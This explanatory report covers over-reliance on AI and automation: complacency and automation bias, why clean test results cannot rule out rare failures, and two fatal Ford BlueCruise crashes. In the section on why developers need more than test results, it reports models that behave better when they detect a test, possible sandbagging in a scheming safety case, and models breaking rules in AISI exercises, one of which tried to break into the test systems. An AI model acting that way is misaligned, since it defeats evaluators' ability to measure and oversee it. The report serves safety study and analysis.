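# Serious Accidents and Misuse from Over-reliance on Tested AI Systems

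## What over-reliance on AI is and how it leads to harm

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means trusting a system's output or actions more than its reliability in that situation warrants. It has contributed to deaths, injuries, lost data and crime, often involving systems that had passed their makers' tests and had safeguards. The systems include driver assistance, hospital software, chatbots and weapons.

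An invented example shows how harm from over-reliance usually happens. A bookkeeper uses an AI assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and prepares about 40 payments a week. It gets 99 in 100 payments right, and most of its mistakes are small, such as a wrong reference number. In the first week she compares every payment with its invoice and finds nothing wrong, which has about a 67% chance of happening at this error rate. By the third week she approves the list without opening the invoices. Some months later the assistant confuses two companies with similar names and prepares a payment of £9,000 to the wrong one. The bank requires a second approval only for payments above £10,000, so this one goes through. Nobody notices until the unpaid supplier complains, and by then the company that received the money has gone bankrupt.

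The loss happened in four steps: the system erred, the person did not notice, the safeguard (any measure meant to prevent or limit harm, here the bank's limit) did not take effect, and nobody could undo the damage. If any one of these had gone differently, the only loss would have been a few minutes' work. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hoffmann (2025) uses the term "chain of harm" for the series of events between a system's deployment and the injury or loss.

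The 99% figure is also an average. The assistant may be almost perfect with regular suppliers but wrong one time in five when two suppliers' names look alike. The same trust in the assistant can be reasonable in the first case and over-reliance in the second, which is why the definition refers to reliability in a particular situation.

### Over-reliance, complacency and bias

In this definition, trusting a system means acting on what it produces. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as behavior and distinguishes it from trust as a state of mind. It covers both accepting a wrong output and handing over a task that the person should have kept. People seldom over-rely on a system on purpose, but they can do so even when they doubt it, for instance to save time.

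Two narrower terms describe how over-reliance comes about. The first, automation complacency, means monitoring a system less because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. On that account, the bookkeeper stopped opening invoices partly because she had other work to do.

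Automation bias is following a system's advice instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. The bookkeeper would have shown it if she had opened the invoice, seen the other company's name and approved the payment anyway because the assistant had prepared it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term more broadly to include complacency, and divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. In one of its examples, which involves no AI, the UK Post Office kept trusting a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence against it, and 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, faced wrongful prosecution for embezzlement.

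People who over-rely on AI often do not realize that anything is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an AI coding tool that sometimes produced faulty code that still passed the automatic checks. The programmers submitted 43 of 71 pieces of work containing such code without fixing the fault. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, although the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

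### Two meanings of "misuse"

Older writing on automation has its own word for over-reliance, and the word now causes confusion. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, who worked in human factors, the study of how people operate machines, sorted people's dealings with automation under four headings:

- *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off.
- *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions.
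- *Disuse* is neglecting automation or using it too little.
- *Abuse* is what designers and managers do when they automate a function without regard to the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes whatever the machine leaves over.

They added that abuse can push operators into either misuse or disuse.

In current writing on AI, "misuse" usually means deliberate harmful use. Hoffmann defines it as using a system to do harm against its developer's intentions, as when criminals have a chatbot write malicious software. Safety regulators still use the word in an older sense that doesn't require intent to harm. Kahn and colleagues quote the US road-safety agency, which found that "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. A driver who stops watching the road intends no harm, and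 measures aimed at criminals would not help that driver. From here on, this report uses "misuse" only for deliberate harmful use.

### Why the person in charge is often unready

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can enlarge the problems with human operators that it was supposed to remove. The paper is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, and its argument is the classic reply to the claim that the bookkeeper should simply have paid attention.

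Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. Designers also make errors, which cause problems in operation. They leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that consists mainly of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Operators need practice to take over well from an automated system. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced operator. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators need a feel for the current state of the process too. Bainbridge noted that manual operators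 might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it, whereas someone who must step in suddenly has only minimal information. The takeover comes when something has already gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual.

Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies which found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, and Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

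Another difficulty, which applies strongly to AI, is that a company installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the machine weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly argue that the remaining errors of language models, the systems behind chatbots, become more convincing and harder to detect as the models improve.

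Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations would lack. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, systems that take actions such as running commands or changing files. People who learn a trade while agents do the work may never learn enough to step in. Experts also over-rely on agents, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses one to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

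Direct evidence that AI erodes professional skill is still scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found one study that measured it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI that helps doctors spot growths. The share of these examinations in which the 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients or in the season could account for some of the fall. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill, so the doctors may just have been looking less carefully. Lost skill and less careful looking would both fit Bainbridge's account, but they would call for different remedies.

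### User, organisation and developer

The over-reliance described so far has been by users, but deployers and developers can over-rely on AI too. Hoffmann distinguishes the user of a system from the developer that built it and the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use. If an insurance company runs a customer-service chatbot on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and its customers are the users.

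An organisation over-relies on AI when it builds its procedures around a system's output and does not check the results as a whole. ETS, a testing company, used voice recognition to look for stand-ins in an English test that immigrants took for British visas. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. ETS required two members of staff to agree before it declared a result invalid, but the reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas based on ETS's findings and began deportations. A reviewer listening to one recording might not have noticed a problem that should have been clear to anyone who looked at the total, and Hoffmann concludes that nobody assessed the results as a whole.

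A developer over-relies on a system when it trusts its own tests and assumptions too much. Kahn and colleagues give the example of MCAS, flight-control software that Boeing added to its 737 Max (again, not AI). Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. US accident investigators found that the pilots had not responded to the software's unintended activation as Boeing had assumed they would when it rated the hazard. AI developers can make the same mistake by trusting a good test score, which is weak evidence about failures too rare for the test to catch.

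These errors can reinforce one another when each party relies on checks it expects someone else to make. Suppose the maker of the bookkeeper's assistant tested it on ordinary invoices and counted on customers to review the payments. Her employer heard about the 99% and dropped the rule that a second person must sign. The bookkeeper assumed that a product sold to thousands of firms had been through stricter checks than hers.

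### Six mechanisms of harm

Over-reliance is only one of the ways AI leads to harm. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 reported cases in the AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit runs. Three of the six involve an intention to harm.

| Mechanism | Source of the harm |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose, as with weapons or apps that make fake nude images |
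| AI misuse | A user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker makes the system leak data, malfunction or ignore its safeguards |
| AI failures | The system makes errors, breaks down or gives biased results |
| Failures of human oversight | The person supervising the system does not catch or overrule its errors |
| Integration harm | A system that works as intended has harmful side effects in the setting where an organisation puts it |

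Accidents with hands-free driving, driverless taxis, hospital software and AI agents mostly combine an AI failure with a failure of human oversight. Harm to chatbot users can involve an AI failure, and also integration harm when a general-purpose product reaches people in distress. When criminals get past a model's refusals, the case involves both an attack and misuse, since the attack often makes the misuse possible. In these cases, the developers and deployers relied too much on the safeguard. Missile defences and targeting systems are designed to do harm, but they belong among these cases because they may strike the wrong target and their operators may allow it.

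Hoffmann tested the scheme on a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 of them to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism, though an incident could have several. Ibrahim and colleagues searched the same database for over-reliance specifically. They used three language models to label 1,339 incidents and found that over-reliance made up a sustained share of reports over the past decade. Neither count measures how common such events are, because the database depends on what journalists choose to report and would probably not include a bookkeeper's loss of £9,000.

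### The opposite error

People also reject systems that are right, which Parasuraman and Riley called disuse. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted in *A Framework of Automation Use* that research had found both over-reliance and disuse to be frequent. Disuse can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, under extreme stress and with other fighting under way, reported a descending military aircraft.

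False alarms are a more ordinary cause. Parasuraman and Riley observed that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. For example, an alarm might catch 99% of faults and go off wrongly in only 1% of normal checks. If the machine has a fault in one of every 1,000 checks, then in 100,000 checks the alarm will sound for 99 of the 100 real faults and for 999 of the 99,900 normal checks. Only about one alarm in eleven is real, so operators soon learn to ignore them all.

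The aim is to match trust to reliability. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. This definition is demanding, because someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results without meeting it, as the bookkeeper did for months. General knowledge of AI does not guarantee appropriate reliance either. Hoffmann cites research in which people who knew little about AI relied more on its recommendations, while those who knew a good deal distrusted them too much and made less accurate decisions as a result.

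## What passing a test proves about rare failures

A clean test result shows that a system does not fail often, but how often it might still fail depends mainly on the number of trials. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, n independent trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 clean trials, for example, the rate could still be as high as about 1%.

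To derive the rule, suppose a system fails each trial with probability p. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p and, if the trials are independent, all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to find the failure rate at which the system would pass every trial only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

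The 95% means that a system with a true failure rate above 3/n would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 3/n, which also depends on what the tester knew beforehand. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the system fails once during the test, the 3 becomes about 4.7 at 95% confidence.

In the invented example, the bookkeeper ran a small test when she compared her first 40 payments with their invoices. Finding no mistakes ruled out error rates above about 7%. The assistant's actual error rate was 1%, but an assistant that got 5% of payments wrong would still have had a 13% chance of making no mistakes in those 40. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective article with no new measurements, argues that satisfactory experiences like hers can increase people's reliance faster than the evidence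 warrants, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct it.

### Matching the human road-death rate

Fatal crashes are so rare per mile that test drives reveal little about them. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, treats each mile as a trial and calculates that autonomous vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

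The figure has changed little since. *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a press release from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, gives a rate of 1.19 for 2024 and an estimated 1.10 for 2025. At the 2025 rate, the required distance is about 272 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the distance to about 294 million miles. As human drivers get safer, an autonomous vehicle has to drive farther to show that it matches them.

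Even 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that the vehicles never kill anyone. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the vehicles were 20% safer than people, if they were, the same fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Testing the rates of more common events takes much less driving. Showing that the vehicles match the human rate would take 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015, and commercial driverless taxis have since driven far more.

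Critics have objected to RAND's choice of benchmark. The blog Driverless Future points out that RAND counted deaths, although one crash can kill several people. By the blog's figures, counting fatal crashes instead would raise the requirement by about 9%. Koopman (2025), in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called the RAND paper dated. He objected, among other things, that comparisons may set vehicles driving in low-risk conditions against a human average that includes dangerous ones. He added that an overall rate can hide a transfer of risk, for example if a new vehicle killed fewer passengers but more pedestrians. These objections make safety harder to demonstrate, so they don't undermine the main conclusion. Another engineer in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* likened that conclusion to the findings of Butler and Finelli and of Littlewood and Strigini, who studied the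 reliability of critical software in the 1990s.

### From test prompts to a billion uses

Language models are much cheaper to test than cars, but people also use them far more. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. The rule of three shows how much a clean result leaves open:

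| Clean test prompts | Highest failure rate left open | Failures possible in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The last column gives upper limits. A model that passes 100,000 prompts might produce 30,000 harmful answers in a billion uses, or none at all, and passing the test doesn't show which. If the model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a million, it has about a 90% chance of passing, and users will then get about 1,000 harmful answers in a billion uses. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm, since a thousand wrong reference numbers would matter much less than a thousand answers that encourage suicide.

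### Why the real rate may be higher

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use, and that the system stays the same. Tests of AI often break these assumptions, and the true failure rate can then be well above 3/n.

Test cases that are too similar are not independent. A thousand rewordings of ten questions provide little more evidence than ten trials, because a model that handles one wording will probably handle the others. Ten trials without a failure can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as 26%.

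Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of testing and those of use, can do more damage. Suppose the maker of the bookkeeper's assistant tested it on 1,000 invoices without an error, but only ten came from suppliers with similar names. The bound is 0.3% for invoices in general, but again 26% for invoices of this kind. A customer with many such suppliers would be relying on the 0.3% bound when only the 26% bound applied.

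Similarly, in March 2023 a driverless Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that the software had guessed where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus, and had rejected data from the car's laser sensor, which had detected the bus correctly. Experts had thought such a crash nearly impossible for a car with three kinds of sensor.

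Testers could have thought to include an articulated bus, but there are some failures that nobody thinks of until they happen. Cummings gives the example of phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason and the vehicle behind may run into it. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models. More trials can reveal such a failure only if they include the conditions that trigger it, and testers can't ensure that when nobody knows the cause.

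The system can also change after it is tested. After a software update, the miles or prompts an earlier version completed no longer count in full, and a cautious tester would start again from zero. Even without an update, new vehicles and road layouts gradually make a model's training out of date, which Cummings calls model drift. Kasneci and Kasneci note that some AI systems store information from one conversation and use it in the next. Testing a fresh copy with single questions would miss faults that build up over weeks of use.

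*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently in use. For example, one version of the invoice assistant might identify suppliers by their bank details and another by their names. If no suppliers in the test invoices have similar names, both versions score 99%, but only the second confuses suppliers with similar names in use. The test score does not show which version the customer has received. A maker that retrains its model on the same data therefore cannot assume that the old test results still hold.

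### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to make up for the shortage of test prompts by learning more from each one. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so a prompt that the model refuses once may still have, say, a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. They estimated this chance, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability, by sampling many answers to the prompt or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model was to produce a particular harmful text.

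In a typical test, most prompts have tiny elicitation probabilities and a few have much larger ones. As people send more prompts, the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to rise. Jones and colleagues found that it rises in a regular way, as they expected from extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches, then −log Q(n) follows a power law in n, so plotting it against n on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. They fitted this line to the ten highest values in the test and extended it to larger n.

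Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% each have at least a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴) of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% at least one in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and under the power law it falls by a quarter of its current value with each further tenfold increase in rarity. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have about a one-in-180 chance, the worst of 100,000 about one in 50, and the worst of a million about one in 18. The developer would have a warning of a serious weakness even if the test had produced no harmful answers.

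To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low matter most because they give developers false confidence. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off.

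Many small risks can also add up. If 10,000 prompts each have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found a high overall risk in their data even where no single prompt was especially dangerous.

The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Extending the line from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses is a millionfold extrapolation, which the researchers expect to hold but did not check. They also drew the test and "deployment" prompts from the same source, so the results do not cover distribution shift or attackers who change their approach after each refusal. Finally, the method cannot estimate the risk of a failure that nobody has thought of, because someone must first specify the harmful behavior.

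### Why developers need more than test results

*Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) reports that the most advanced models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested. This makes their good behavior in tests weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere, since they may act differently when they see no sign of a test. In a small experiment for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 model a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, and in 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior. Peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it tentative. The size of the effect in developers' own safety tests is mostly unknown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company's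 report on its Mythos 5.2 model for giving little or no estimate of it.

Engineers in other industries do more than test a dangerous product. They also write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, arguing that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasons that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini's test results indicate it lacks at least one of these.

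Six outside reviewers examined this safety case one day a week for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked such stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. The case did not specify whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory it might have in use, and it offered no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed.

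The reviewers also argued that product testing alone cannot justify deploying an AI system capable of severe harm. Aviation, nuclear power, car making and medical devices all require evidence about the developer as well, including how it looks for hazards and manages safety. The rule of three suggests why, because the acceptable rate for an accident that could kill hundreds of people is too low for any affordable test to confirm. Some of the confidence has to come from knowing how people built the system and who controls changes to it.

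Barrett and colleagues disputed the premise about stealth by citing two accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. An AI system with the same access could cause a similar accident even if it had passed every test for scheming.

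The review may hold DeepMind to a standard it was not trying to meet. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a recognised way to offset the bias of the people who wrote the safety case. They described the safety case's gaps as typical of the field and praised DeepMind for publishing it.

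### What tests are good at

The rule of three limits what a clean result can prove, but testing is still useful because any fault it reveals gives the developer something to fix, however few trials it took. Barrett and colleagues themselves call capability tests valuable evidence about how a model behaves at a given time. Despite the surprises she describes, Cummings considers testing, especially in the real world, the key to reducing the chance of coding errors in self-driving cars.

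Common faults show up quickly in testing. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic a set of cybersecurity exercises with explicit rules, with 475 runs per model. Each model broke the rules in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its runs. A fault that occurs in 7.8% of runs has only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of not appearing in 100 independent runs. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some violations.

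Tests like these also help people choose between systems. Of the five models, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of rule-breaking, at 14.1%, and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8%. Chance alone would not normally produce a gap that large in that many runs. But it could easily produce the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a rate of 12.6%, so the test doesn't show which of those two breaks rules more often. AISI found no clear link between a model's general ability and its rate of rule-breaking, and concluded that training methods had a large influence, which gives developers a place to start looking for a remedy.

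One of the most serious violations came from an exercise that had no solution because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems. Nobody had designed a test for that behavior, but a security alert exposed the attempt, which did no damage.

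## Hands-free driving: two fatal Ford crashes in 2024

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles on American highways and killed three people. The model had done well in emergency-braking tests by three safety organisations, but none of those tests involved approaching a stationary car at more than about 50 mph. Both cars were going at over 70 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the crashes together. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), attributes both partly to the drivers' over-reliance on the system.

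### What BlueCruise does

BlueCruise is a partial automation system, meaning it steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver must keep watching the road and stay responsible. It combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with a system that keeps the car in the middle of its lane. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph on highways Ford has designated for hands-free driving. On other roads with suitable lane markings, they must keep their hands on the wheel but can set a speed of up to 113 mph.

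The driver has to notice whatever the system misses. A camera on the steering column follows the driver's eyes, and if they leave the road for five seconds in a row, the car warns the driver. If the driver ignores this and several more urgent warnings, the car slows to about 6 mph or stops.

Above 65 mph, the cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle that the car's sensors have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid phantom braking, since the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph limit. At highway speed, only the driver or a separate emergency-braking system could prevent a collision with a stopped car.

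### The San Antonio crash

On the evening of February 24, a 44-year-old man was driving his Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions to a charging station. He had bought the car new, it had covered nearly 12,000 miles, and he knew how BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, worked. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the middle lane. The road was straight and lit, so the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A driver farther ahead had seen it and changed lanes in time. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Neither he nor the car braked or swerved, and the Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the limit, killing the Honda's driver.

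The car had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the impact and again 8 seconds before it. A detailed record of his gaze during the last five seconds shows that he looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. In one experiment that the NTSB cites, people who saw brief clips of road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one. A stopped car on a nearly empty highway is at least as unexpected, so he was unlikely to notice it in such short glances.

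### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, shortly after 3 a.m., a Toyota Prius broke down in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The driver of a Hyundai Elantra stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman in a Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the cars, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his. Again, neither the Ford's driver nor its systems braked or swerved.

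The Elantra would have been visible from at least 524 feet away on that curve. That gave the driver about five seconds at her speed, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. Another car swerved around the stopped vehicles just before the crash and may have hidden them for part of that time. A picture from the Ford's camera, taken two seconds before the impact, shows her upright with her eyes open and facing forward, holding up a dark object that looks like a phone. Investigators used a hospital test to estimate her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired.

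### Why the emergency brakes did not act

Emergency braking was on in both cars, but it never activated. The Philadelphia car kept more data, which show that the system detected the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact. The detection had a confidence score of zero on a scale from zero to five, and braking required a five. The radar had probably detected the Elantra while the camera had not, and carmakers are reluctant to trigger hard braking on a radar signal alone.

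Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to brake for a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling at high speed at night. A buyer could easily have thought otherwise from the manual, which stated that the system could detect vehicles at any speed the car could reach, although it might perform less well at night.

The tests did not cover these conditions either. The US government tested automatic braking for a stationary car ahead at speeds up to 25 mph, as did the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) tested it up to about 50 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs nine times as much road to brake to a stop from 75 mph as from 25 mph. The Mach-E's good scores were correct for the speeds tested, but the two crashes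 happened outside the tested conditions, which makes them a case of distribution shift. The NTSB concluded that if the car in Philadelphia had been travelling at 45 mph, it would have been more likely to warn the driver in time or to make the collision less severe.

A newer federal standard does address crashes like these. As of March 2026, it was due to apply to most new cars from September 2029. Cars will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least begin braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that if the Ford in San Antonio had started braking 146 feet away, the distance a car needs to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. In rear-end collisions, that reduction cuts the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to under 1%. However, the standard does not guarantee this benefit, because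 it does not specify how much a car must slow down from speeds above 62 mph.

### How the monitor missed both drivers

In San Antonio, the driver-monitoring system failed because any glance at the road, even for 0.2 seconds, restarted its five-second timer. The driver spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the screen, and the system classified him as attentive throughout. The NTSB estimated that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of roughly the last 30 seconds.

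The timer's limit was also long to begin with. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to react to a sudden hazard, and had more collisions. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds to react and had no collisions. Ford's monitor let drivers look away for three times as long as 1.6 seconds before its first warning.

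The driver-monitoring camera in the Philadelphia car points up at the driver's face from the steering column and cannot capture anything held between the top of the wheel and the windshield. Investigators put a man in the same position in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone held there, first upright and then sideways. Both times, the system recorded that he was looking through the windshield. The test shows that the woman could have used her phone without getting a warning, but it does not prove that she did. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators never gained access to the phone itself.

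Eye-tracking has the same limit as Bainbridge's written log, because a driver can face the road without noticing what is on it. Even so, stricter monitoring is possible, as Euro NCAP's requirements for its top safety ratings show:

| | Ford's monitor in the two cars | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| First warning for one long look away | After 5 seconds | After 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after 10 seconds in total within 30 |
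| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds for repeated short looks |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

These requirements come from a 2025 edition of the protocol, so they did not apply when Ford built the cars in 2022. The detailed record of the driver's gaze in the San Antonio crash is also too short to show how much earlier a system that met them would have given a warning.

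The NTSB considered Ford's camera an improvement on systems that only sense whether the driver is turning the wheel. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

### Settings that removed protection

Drivers could switch off emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise. The NTSB criticized this option because it removes a layer of protection when the driver may be paying less attention. The option played no part in these crashes, because both drivers had left emergency braking on.

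The speed settings did matter in Philadelphia. The Mach-E has an optional feature that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the cruising speed to match, but drivers can set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. In the 45 mph work zone, it would have held the car to 65 at most. The car was going 72, so investigators inferred that the driver was not using the feature. This assumes that the camera had read the work-zone signs. The car's stored map still gave the limit as 55, which would have allowed 75, and the car kept no record of whether the feature was on. Either way, BlueCruise let her drive hands-free through the work zone at 27 mph over the limit. Ford had not programmed it to be more cautious there as long as the lanes stayed open and wide enough.

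### Alcohol, speed and over-reliance

The evidence for over-reliance is stronger in San Antonio. Police found no signs that the Ford driver was intoxicated, and nothing suggested that he was tired. The Honda's driver had about four times the legal blood alcohol limit, which may be why he had stopped in the middle lane, though investigators could not establish the reason. His drinking does not explain why the Ford driver failed to see the stopped car.

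The main alternative explanation is ordinary distraction, since people also look at navigation screens when they steer by hand. The length of time he looked away makes this less likely. He kept looking back at the screen after two warnings, and someone steering by hand would probably have drifted out of the lane or looked up for longer to avoid drifting.

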